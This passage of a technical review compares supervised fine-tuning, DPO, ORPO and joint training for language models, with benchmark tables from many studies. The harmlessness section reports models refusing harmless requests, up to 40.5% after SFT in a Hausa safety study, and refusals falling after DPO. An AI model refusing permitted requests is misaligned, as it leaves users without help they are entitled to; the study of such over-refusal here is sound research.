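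For DPO, though, a developer hardly needs a predictor, because trying several starting points is cheap. DPO on an 8B model with 10,000 examples costs a couple of dollars in GPU time, whereas each reinforcement learning run in the study by Kang and colleagues took up to five days. A developer can save the SFT model after one, two, three and five passes, run DPO from each on the same pairs, and keep the model that performs best.

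## When do two stages beat either one alone?

A model trained with SFT and then DPO has seen more data than one trained with SFT alone. If it scores higher, the preference comparisons may have taught it something that demonstrations can't, but the same number of extra demonstrations might have helped just as much.

Researchers can separate these explanations by fixing the total number of examples, so that each added comparison replaces a demonstration. Developers can use the results to decide which data to buy. Researchers can also test whether rejected answers add anything by training one model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones. Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the total in their budget sweep and found that SFT alone did better below about 1,000 examples, while using both stages did better above 10,000.

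Unequal training can make a comparison unfair even when the data are matched. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) found that SFT alone beat DPO alone on OPT-350M, a small model, but SFT ran for two passes over the data, while DPO ran for one and used LoRA. Applying DPO after SFT did improve the model. A dataset designed for DPO may also bias the comparison in DPO's favour. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, therefore repeated its comparison on data selected to suit SFT, including a set in which every preferred answer had fewer than 30 words. DPO still had an advantage on these data, though a smaller one.

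### Zephyr's four-way test

The best-known test that reuses the same answers is in the Zephyr paper, where Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, using about 200,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each UltraFeedback prompt came with four answers rated by GPT-4. They used the top-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Every stage was a single pass over its data.

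| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (% of wins against DaVinci003) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT alone | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

The key control is the model with two rounds of SFT. Its second round used the same prompts and top-rated answers as DPO and left out only the rejected answers, yet the model got worse on both tests. This suggests that DPO's benefit didn't come just from showing the model 64,000 more good answers. The control is especially useful because Pan and colleagues found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers, which might suggest that imitating those answers would be enough.

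The advantage of two stages over SFT alone is less certain. Adding DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36, but the AlpacaEval scores differed by only 0.4 points, and each had a standard error of about 1.2. The released Zephyr model, which was trained with three passes of DPO, did better on both tests.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. On MT-Bench, the released model scored 0.7 points higher than this SFT model and 2.0 points higher than the public SFT model in the DEITA comparison.

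GPT-4 both rated the training answers and judged the two tests, so DPO may partly have trained the model to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. But the control model was also trained on the answers GPT-4 rated highest, and it did worse.

DPO alone did badly at least partly because the model never learned when to stop. On a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, it gave the same answer as the two-stage model, word for word, and then wrote a string of empty chat turns. Relatively few demonstrations can fix a problem like this, so the low score doesn't show that a model needs 200,000 of them before DPO.

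### What the rejected answer adds

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) uses a small example to show that SFT and DPO can produce different models from the same preference pair. Suppose a model has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the only training pair marks A as better than B. SFT reaches its lowest loss only when A has 100% probability. DPO can reach its lowest loss with A at 20%, B at 0% and C at 80%, because C isn't in the pair. At those probabilities, the SFT loss on A would still be 1.61.

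In practice, C stands for everything else the model might write. Unlike in a base model, most of that is reasonable after SFT, so DPO can make B less likely without much harm. More SFT would instead train the model to copy A, which hurts if A is worse than what the model would have written.

The same thing seems to have happened with the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on the chosen answers lowered the SFT model's score on every test, while DPO on pairs containing those answers improved the model. Its developers suspect that the chosen answers, which Qwen3 32B wrote, were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen. Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiments support this explanation. The benefit of DPO also lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. The model without DPO never overtook the one with it, although each result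 comes from a single run.

### When DPO adds little to SFT

Feng and Yang compared SFT alone, DPO alone and both stages on the small GPT-2 model. The main task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with 283,000 labelled examples. The best accuracy on held-out data was 89.9% for SFT, 89.5% for DPO and 90.1% for SFT followed by DPO. With one run per setting, these results are close to a tie. Increasing the data from 28,300 to 283,000 examples made a much larger difference, raising SFT's accuracy from 83.9% to 88.7%.

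DPO didn't need SFT here because the task has only two possible answers. The pairs put the correct label against the wrong one, so when training makes the wrong label less likely, the correct one must become more likely.

Their poetry experiment also compares one stage with two on a nearly fixed budget. Using all 131 training sonnets for SFT gave a score of about 41.75 on chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a text shares with Shakespeare's original. Using half for SFT and the rest for DPO gave 41.74. The model generated the rejected continuations, so both versions needed the same human-written poems. Dividing such a small set between two stages made no measurable difference.

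Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, tested something close to the small-then-large recipe. Over about a year, seven specialists built 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs to teach a model to answer in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Experts then compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the SFT model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Between the SFT model and the model trained with both stages, they preferred the two-stage model in 28.0% of judgements and the SFT model in 20.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.166).

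A sample of 150 prompts could easily miss a modest benefit, so the result doesn't show that the pairs were useless. But the way they were built may have limited their benefit. The experts had looked for prompts that existing models answered unacceptably, then written or edited better answers. Sencar and colleagues later paired the unacceptable answers with the curated ones, so the SFT model may already have imitated many of the chosen answers. But the experts had rejected the bad answers while looking for prompts, so the pairs probably cost little extra, and even a small gain from DPO could be worth the money.

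On some tasks, DPO mainly makes a model more consistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models on formal reasoning problems whose solutions a program can check. With 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO version solved 25 others and the SFT version 8 others. At 27 billion parameters, DPO added only 7 problems but raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points.

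Which method scores better can even depend on the measure. In *AD4EDU* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to describe the visual content of university lectures. DPO didn't reliably beat SFT in head-to-head comparisons on 150 moments from lectures. One judge that scored answers against a rubric rated the DPO version higher, by 6.32 to 5.37, but this result conflicted with every other measure in the study.

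### A winner that changes with model size

The reversal between small and large models in Li's experiments, described earlier as a warning about small-scale tests, is also evidence about when comparisons become more useful than demonstrations. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. For these post-trained models, SFT and DPO were each an additional stage, and no run combined the two. The table gives accuracy when the answer must also be in the expected format:

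| Model size | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

SFT improved the 1.5B model by 23.2 points, and DPO improved it by 17.9. For the 7B model, the gains were 0.6 points from SFT and 8.0 from DPO. The 7B model had little left to learn from the dataset's solutions. The DPO pairs may have suited it better because they came from models' own answers.

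The strange scores at 3 billion parameters come from the answer format. Under a looser rule that accepts the right number in other formats, the 3B model scored 62.9% before training, about 44% after SFT and 43% after DPO. Both methods therefore made the model much worse under the looser rule, even though they raised its score under the stricter one. At 7 billion parameters, the looser rule cuts DPO's lead over SFT from 7.4 points to 4.7, so more than a third of the lead came from format, which a developer could perhaps have fixed with less effort.

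The comparison isn't entirely fair to SFT. Li used the same low learning rate for both methods, although developers usually give SFT a much higher one, and the two methods used different answers to the same problems. The 7B models were also trained with LoRA, while the main runs on smaller models updated all the weights. LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal, because switching to it at 3B changed SFT's score by only 0.3 points and left SFT ahead.

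A better form of DPO probably wouldn't have changed the ranking at 1.5 billion parameters. Li ran 20 versions of preference tuning five times each, and none was significantly better than ordinary DPO. The best averaged 53.9%, slightly below SFT.

The choice between methods hardly mattered outside the training task. On the harder MATH benchmark, the 1.5B model scored 27.0% after SFT and 26.5% after DPO. On three tests of general reasoning, both versions averaged within 0.3 points of the model's score before training. A developer who wants a broadly better model can't learn much from a large difference between the methods on GSM8K.

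### Chat models and the number of pairs

Chat is where DPO makes the largest difference. Feng and Pilanci gave six models one pass of SFT on each of four datasets, then compared several preference-tuning methods. These are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4, with GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Dataset | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Tutoring conversations | 6.8 | 24.2 |
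| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tutoring conversations | 10.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 7.4 | 18.9 |

The tutoring preference pairs needed no new answers. The chosen answer was the tutor's first reply in a conversation, and the rejected one was a later reply that addressed the question less directly. In a study, 107 people agreed with the automatic judge. Choosing among answers from four methods on the tutoring data, they picked DPO's 28.8% of the time and SFT's 16.6%.

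DPO used about 3.6 times as much compute as SFT on the tutoring data, and no model received further SFT as a control. The results therefore show that adding DPO after SFT helps, but not how much of the gain more SFT could have produced. DPO without SFT often failed to beat a large model trained with SFT alone.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested how many preference pairs a chat model needs by taking Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat and applying DPO, KTO and two similar methods to subsets of UltraFeedback's 63,000 pairs. All four methods scored highest on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. The SFT stage had used about 200,000 demonstrations, so the best mix in this test had at least 20 demonstrations per pair, the opposite of combining a small supervised dataset with a larger preference dataset.

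This is hard to reconcile with Zephyr, which used the same base model and the same two datasets but improved with three passes over all the pairs. The most likely explanation is training settings, because a setting that works for 5,000 pairs may overtrain the model on 63,000. Whatever the cause, a few thousand pairs can be enough to improve a chat model that has had plenty of SFT, though the result doesn't show that the 200,000 demonstrations were worth collecting.

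Saeidi and colleagues also found that two stages did worst on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model scored 63.1 after DPO alone, 60.9 after SFT alone and 59.9 after both. Multiple-choice questions don't require a model to write a well-formed reply or stop at the right point, so skipping SFT does less harm there. On MT-Bench, DPO alone scored below SFT, although KTO and one other method did about as well without SFT as with it.

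Saeidi and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct and found that DPO on UltraFeedback and further SFT on UltraChat gave nearly equal MT-Bench scores, 7.51 and 7.47. DPO scored much higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (68.2 against 49.5), and lower on GSM8K (33.6 against 37.7). TruthfulQA doesn't measure harmlessness, since a model can avoid repeating misconceptions and still help someone write a threatening letter. The study left safety to future work.

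### Harmlessness

The most useful comparison for harmlessness gave SFT and DPO the same data and the same number of examples. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) trained two base models and two instruction-tuned ones on up to 11,200 examples, with five runs per setting. The harmlessness data came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and each pair had a safe answer as the chosen one and an unsafe answer as the rejected one. A separate model then scored how toxic the trained models' writing was, with higher scores meaning less toxic:

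| Model | Toxicity score, SFT | Toxicity score, DPO | AlpacaEval, SFT | AlpacaEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, tuned from LLaMA | 2.2 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 1.9 | −3.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.0 |

DPO made both instruction-tuned models less toxic than SFT did, without making them less helpful. On the base models, it lowered helpfulness and had opposite effects on toxicity. This is good evidence for putting DPO after instruction tuning, although the tuned models had also trained on many more examples by the end. DPO also had an advantage over SFT because it was set to update seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, while SFT updated only two.

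Base Mistral's collapse varied with the training setup. The runs in the table used QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. With ordinary LoRA, the toxicity score after DPO was 0.6 instead of −3.7. With QLoRA and a different safety dataset from Anthropic, the toxicity score was an excellent 3.2, but the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 39.5% to 14.9%. The model may have produced harmless text only because it was too damaged to produce anything useful.

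The effect of more examples also depended on the starting model. As training went on, DPO kept improving Mistral 7B Instruct at following instructions and avoiding toxic text, while more SFT did little for it or made it worse. Base Mistral improved with more SFT and got worse with more DPO. DPO's toxicity score on Mistral 7B Instruct also varied with the type of preference pair: 3.5 with harmlessness pairs, 2.2 with helpfulness pairs and about zero with a mixture of the two. The two types may have conflicted, since the more helpful answer to a dangerous question is sometimes the less safe one.

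A recent study in Hausa, a West African language, looked at whether models refuse too much as well as too little. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples that people had corrected, then repeated the training with 7,000 machine-translated examples added. They applied SFT first and then DPO to the same examples:

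| Training | Harmless requests refused | Fluency of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Every version of the model refused all 500 harmful test requests, even the untrained one, which wrote Hausa too poorly to help with anything. Counting only refusals would therefore have shown no room for improvement.

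Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. But DPO may simply have undone the SFT, since it returned both scores almost exactly to where they had been before SFT. The additional data helped SFT but not DPO, probably because both answers in each machine-translated pair were safe, so the model could learn little from them about when to refuse.

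DPO after instruction tuning can also make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues used it to try to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more often, the model's refusals fell by more than half. *AdvisorQA*, a 2024 study of personal advice, found that the first stage, SFT, made models more helpful but also more harmful. It also found that DPO then improved them in a safer direction than PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Evidently, demonstrations of helpful advice can also teach harmful advice if no one has checked them for it.

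### Results by task, size and amount of data

The table combines these results with the budget sweep. "Over" marks a comparison between single methods, with no model trained on both.

| Task | Model | Data | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, helpfulness and instructions | Base, 7B to 8B | Under 1,000 examples in total | SFT alone |
| Summaries, helpfulness and instructions | Base, 7B to 8B | Over 10,000 in total | SFT then DPO |
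| General chat | Base, 7B | 200,000 demonstrations, 64,000 pairs | SFT then DPO |
| General chat | Above 8B | Any fixed total | No good evidence |
| Grade-school maths | Base, 7B to 8B | Over 10,000 in total | SFT then DPO, by a little |
| Grade-school maths | Post-trained, 1.5B | 7,473 problems | SFT over DPO |
| Grade-school maths | Post-trained, 7B | 7,473 problems | DPO over SFT |
| Recognising paraphrases | Base, 124M | 283,000 examples | Near tie |
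| Continuing sonnets | Base, 124M | 131 poems | Tie between SFT alone and both |
| Avoiding toxic text | Post-trained, 7B | 11,200 examples | DPO over SFT |
| Avoiding toxic text | Base, 7B | 11,200 examples | No consistent winner |
| Refusing only harmful requests | Any size | Any fixed total | No good evidence |

The last gap is probably the most serious for a developer. If one has money for 10,000 safety examples, nobody can yet say whether most of them should be good refusals to imitate or pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. An experiment like the budget sweep could answer this question at modest cost if it also measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how well it wrote.

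## Would training on both kinds of data at once work better?

When a model is trained on demonstrations first, preference tuning may undo part of what it learned from them. This may have happened in the Hausa refusal experiment, where DPO returned both measured habits almost exactly to where they had been before SFT. Several groups have therefore tried training on both kinds of data together.

### How the second stage can undo the first

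DPO penalises departures from the SFT model, but only on the prompts and answers in the preference dataset. Suppose the demonstrations teach a company's report template and the preference pairs are all general chat. No pair contains a report, so the DPO loss stays the same if the template becomes less likely. But the same weights produce both kinds of text, so training on chat can still change how the model writes reports. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that the penalty can't prevent forgetting when the two datasets differ in this way.

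They also prove that training in sequence can fail however long it lasts. They judge a model by a weighted average of the two losses,

$$f_w(\theta) = w\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *w*, between 0 and 1, for the importance of the preference data. The theorem says that there are datasets for which sequential training always ends at least a fixed distance above the lowest possible average, even after any large number of steps. It treats the language model as a single softmax layer over fixed features of bounded size.

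The proof uses a model with one adjustable number θ, one demonstration and one preference pair. The SFT loss is log(1 + e^(−θ/2)) and the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(5+θ/2)), so SFT always pushes θ up and DPO always pushes it down. With equal weights, the average loss is lowest at θ = −5, where it is 2.58. After many DPO steps followed by the same number of SFT steps, θ ends at 0 or above, where the average loss is at least 2.85. Longer training doesn't help, because the last stage keeps pushing θ the same way.

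The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, which is the reverse of the usual order. The two stages could also conflict in the usual order, but the proof doesn't cover that case. It also shows only that some datasets cause this conflict. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts between two real datasets and found some similar prompts with very different answers, but the prompts were similar mainly in sentence structure.

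A bigger problem is that this measure treats any rise in the SFT loss as harmful, even though the loss should rise wherever the comparisons show that people prefer a different answer. Forgetting is a problem only if the model loses something useful, such as a format or a fact, and researchers have to test for that directly.

*CapTrack* (2026) does this for models after instruction tuning and DPO. It compared training on legal data with training on equally large samples of Tülu 3's general data, and found no consistent advantage for the general data. With the general data, models followed instructions slightly less well but kept to output formats better. The paper concludes that changing the data alone doesn't reliably reduce forgetting, so the training method is worth examining too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists joint training as a possible remedy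 and reports that another, merging the weights of two models, failed in its tests.

### Alternating between the two losses

The obvious joint method is to minimise the weighted average directly, computing both losses at every step. In Fernando and colleagues' tests, this took up to 58% longer than training in sequence. They propose two cheaper methods that update the model on only one loss at a time:

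- ALRIGHT chooses at random before each step, using DPO with probability *w* and SFT otherwise.
- MAXRIGHT estimates how far each loss is above the best value it could reach, multiplies the two gaps by their weights, and trains on whichever is larger. It needs a separate training run for each loss beforehand to find those best values.

For ALRIGHT, they prove that the gap to the best average shrinks towards zero as training goes on, under the same assumptions as before.

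They tested all of these on Llama 3 8B with LoRA, using 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. Training in sequence meant four passes in total, SFT first. The scores show how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in held-out pairs:

| Method | Mostly SFT (3 passes to 1, or *w* = 0.25) | Equal | Mostly DPO (1 pass to 3, or *w* = 0.75) |
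|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

There are several reasons to doubt that forgetting explains all of these very large gains of 18 to 31 points. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a version of GPT-4 judged the results, which favors a method that keeps training on the demonstrations until the end. The reference answers were also easy to beat. In one printed example, about keeping coffee grounds fresh, the ALRIGHT model's answer is several times as long as the reference. The methods were much closer on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, where sequential training scored about 73 in all three settings and ALRIGHT scored between 72.7 and 75.5.

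The sequential baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Every run used the same learning rate for SFT and DPO, although DPO usually needs a lower one, and only the joint methods had an early-stopping rule. The joint methods also still included an SFT stage, because their reference model had already been trained on the demonstrations for four epochs.

### ORPO: one loss and no reference model

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, go further and drop both the separate SFT stage and the reference model. They start from the finding that fine-tuning a small model on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's data made the rejected answers more likely too. The two kinds of answer have a lot in common, and the SFT loss doesn't penalize the rejected ones.

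ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds that push. Write *P*(*y*) for the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of answer *y*, and define its odds as *P*(*y*)/(1 − *P*(*y*)). The loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ORPO} = -\log P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The second term, weighted by λ, falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected one's. If *P* is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and their ratio is 1.5. The SFT term is then 0.693, and the preference term is 0.511 before weighting. If training moves the two values of *P* to 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio rises to 3.5 and the terms fall to 0.511 and 0.251.

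ORPO's SFT term should help with the cold-start problem, because it trains the model to write even the parts that the preferred and rejected answers share. ORPO also needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO, because it has no reference model.

Hong and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback. The first AlpacaEval column gives win rates against DaVinci003, and the second gives win rates against GPT-4:

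| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr-Beta (SFT, then DPO) | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 87.9 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO, cleaned UltraFeedback | 91.4 | 12.2 |

The Mistral result is more impressive because ORPO roughly matched Zephyr without using any of the about 200,000 demonstrations in Zephyr's SFT stage. The Phi-2 comparison is less convincing because DPO barely improved on SFT there, which is unusual in chat. The SFT-then-DPO version of Llama 2 produced text that could not be evaluated at all, so something had probably gone wrong in the two-stage baseline.

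Among smaller models, ORPO did better relative to DPO as model size increased. On Anthropic's data, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters and 71% of the time at 1.3 billion. ORPO's answers to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's, which could be a drawback for a developer who plans to add reinforcement learning later.

### Splitting ORPO back into two stages

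The strongest evidence against one-stage training comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who turned ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) into two-stage methods. ASFT is similar to ORPO but raises the chosen answer's odds and lowers the rejected answer's odds separately.

They ran SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers, then trained on the pairs with only the preference term of each loss. The one-stage versions used the same dataset and could make two passes over it, so neither approach had extra answers to learn from. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

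| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model, with the SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT first, then the full loss with the SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT first, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

SFT alone scored 6.7, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4. Two-stage ORPO therefore tied with DPO on this test, but DPO led 17.5 to 15.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The standard errors on the AlpacaEval scores are below 0.9, so ORPO's gain of more than nine points is far too large to be noise in the test.

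The middle row is the most informative because it shows that adding an SFT stage did not help when the second-stage loss still included the SFT term. This fits Zephyr's control experiment, in which a second round of imitating the top-rated answers made the model worse.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain why the SFT term may be redundant by expanding the preference terms. For ASFT, the algebra is short:

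$$-\log\sigma\big(\log \text{odds}(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\log \text{odds}(y_l)\big) = -\log P(y_w) - \log\big(1 - P(y_l)\big)$$

The first part of the result is the SFT loss again, so the separate SFT term only gives imitation more weight. ORPO's preference term expands to the same expression plus a correction,

$$\log\big[P(y_w)(1-P(y_l)) + P(y_l)(1-P(y_w))\big]$$

The argument is weaker for ORPO because of this correction. The preference term as a whole still depends only on the ratio of the two answers' odds, so it doesn't change if both answers become more likely while that ratio stays the same. When training starts from a base model, ORPO therefore needs its SFT term to teach what the two answers share. After an SFT stage, the model has already learned most of that, and further imitation mainly hinders preference training.

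Learning rates may also explain part of the gain. The best rate for one-stage ORPO was twenty times the best rate for training with its preference term after SFT. Two stages can use different rates for learning a new format and for making finer distinctions between answers, while a single stage has to use one rate for both.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then added a beta setting to both preference terms, as in DPO. Tuning it after SFT on UltraChat raised ORPO's score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. These experiments are good evidence against merging the two losses on a single preference dataset. They don't test alternating between separate datasets, the approach Fernando and colleagues used.

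### Two losses, one implied reward

There is a theoretical reason to expect the two losses to combine well. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT and DPO act on the same implied reward, which is the scaled change in an answer's log-probability. SFT raises this reward for the demonstrated answer, and DPO widens the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers.

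This result comes from imitation learning, where the aim is to bring the model's behaviour close to an expert's while a KL penalty keeps it near the base model. If total variation measures the distance between the model's behaviour and the expert's, the objective reduces to the average implied reward of the demonstrations. The base model's log-probability is a constant in this objective, so it drops out of the gradient, leaving ordinary SFT. One step strictly holds only for rewards in a narrow range around zero, so the result is better as a guide to SFT than as an exact account of it.

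Without the penalty, ordinary SFT may move the model too far before DPO begins. Wang and colleagues therefore lowered the SFT learning rate and kept the DPO settings fixed. For Mistral 7B, cutting the rate to a twentieth of its usual value raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score only from 5.7 to 6.7 after SFT, but from 15.6 to 21.5 after DPO. For Llama 3 8B, cutting the rate to a quarter raised the score after DPO from 17.3 to 19.4.

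Two other SFT losses that keep the penalty gave lower scores after SFT but higher scores after DPO. Their final scores on Mistral were 23.1 and 23.6, and the gains on Llama were under a point.

They also started DPO from SFT models saved at different steps. The model's estimate of expected reward at the start of an answer rose quickly and had levelled off by about 150 steps. Scores after DPO followed a similar curve. At their batch size of 128, 150 steps is about 19,000 demonstrations, close to the 10% of UltraChat at which Gorbatovski and colleagues' scores levelled off.

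Wang and colleagues report that their attempts to add the two losses together failed, even though adding them seems natural if both change the same implied reward. One likely reason is that the SFT updates are much larger. If both losses use the total log-probability of an answer and have equal weight, SFT pushes each demonstrated answer up with a strength of 1, while DPO's push starts at half of beta, or 0.05 when beta is 0.1. DPO's push also weakens as the model learns to order a pair correctly, while the SFT loss keeps the same weight on every demonstration. The combined training is therefore mostly imitation unless the SFT loss has a very small weight.

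### One reward from both datasets

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combine the data in the reward model instead. Their method, AIHF, trains it on demonstrations as well as comparisons, much as Bıyık and colleagues did in robotics. AIHF repeats two steps:

1. Train the language model to score well under the current reward model.
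2. Update the reward model so that it scores chosen answers above rejected ones, and demonstrations above the language model's own answers.

The second step resembles making new preference pairs in which a demonstration is the chosen answer and the model's latest attempt is the rejected one. These comparisons become harder as the model improves, so the demonstrations remain useful after SFT.

One motive is imbalanced data, since a reward model trained on a few comparisons may be unreliable. Li and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. A separate reward model scored the results:

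| Method | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| DPO plus a weighted SFT term | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Halving the number of pairs hurt RLHF but barely affected AIHF, which supports the idea that demonstrations can make up for missing comparisons.

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the gains were smaller. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the SFT model averaged 59.5, DPO 63.2, DPO with an SFT term 64.3 and AIHF 64.8. AIHF also generated new answers during training, as online DPO does, so its lead over DPO may not be due entirely to the joint reward. AIHF's reward model scored 76.8 on reasoning, compared with 69.2 for one trained only on comparisons, but it was no better in chat.

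The effect of changing the weight on the SFT term fits the argument about update sizes. DPO with an SFT term averaged 63.5 with a weight of 0.01, 63.8 with 0.001 and 64.3 with 0.0001, the smallest value tested. The demonstrations have very little influence at the smallest weight, so there may be another reason it scored about one point higher than plain DPO.

### Few demonstrations and many comparisons

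Most of these experiments didn't combine a small set of demonstrations with a larger set of preferences. Fernando and colleagues had three or four demonstrations per preference pair, and the Mistral experiment with AIHF had more than three. The closest match is a test on simulated robots with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. AIHF started from a random controller and still did better than RLHF that began by imitating the demonstrations. But the demonstrations were better than anything in the preference data, so a reward learned only from preferences was unlikely to produce equally good behavior.

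Li and colleagues also work through an example of scarce demonstrations, in which a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B. By chance, six of ten demonstrations use A, while 100 comparisons split evenly. SFT trains the model to write A 60% of the time, and RLHF doesn't change this because the comparisons give both answers the same reward. AIHF pools the data and gets (6 + 50)/110, or 51%, much closer to the true 50%.

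This error doesn't harm users, because the answers are equally good, but it would matter more if the demonstrations favoured the worse answer. Suppose six of ten demonstrations use B, but raters prefer A in 60 of 100 comparisons. Pooling the data gives A a 58% chance. The RLHF formula multiplies the SFT model's odds by the exponential of the reward difference divided by beta. With beta at 1, the two sources cancel and A gets 50%, but with beta at 0.1, A gets about 97%. A low beta can therefore keep a small, unrepresentative set of demonstrations from having too much influence, without any joint training.

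Pooling also assumes that demonstrations and comparisons measure the same thing. When comparisons are plentiful, AIHF's formula lets them outweigh the demonstrations, which is sensible if the demonstrations are just a noisier record of the same preferences. But developers often use a few demonstrations to teach a format or fact that doesn't distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one in any comparison, and more comparisons of that kind can't replace those demonstrations.

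ORPO needs only preference data because it uses each chosen answer as a demonstration. This saves the cost of collecting separate demonstrations if the chosen answers are good enough to imitate, but its loss has no term for a separate set of 1,000 expert answers.

With alternating methods, it is hard to decide how often to train on each kind of data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs and trains on one example at a time. If ALRIGHT uses SFT for half the steps, the model will have trained on each demonstration about ten times after one pass over the pairs, which risks overtraining. If it uses SFT in proportion to the data, the model trains on each demonstration about once, but it has trained on only about 100 of them by the time it has trained on 1,000 pairs, so much of the early preference tuning happens before the model has learned how to answer.

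A reasonable compromise would be to run SFT on the demonstrations first, then mix a few of them into preference tuning with a small weight. The model would learn the format early and be somewhat less likely to forget it. A fair test would compare this method with ordinary two-stage training on the same 1,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs, tune the learning rates for both, and check whether each model still uses the demonstrated format after training.

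## Do released models follow this pattern?

Early models trained with human annotators had fewer demonstrations than comparisons. Most of the recent open models with published counts have several times more demonstrations than preference pairs.

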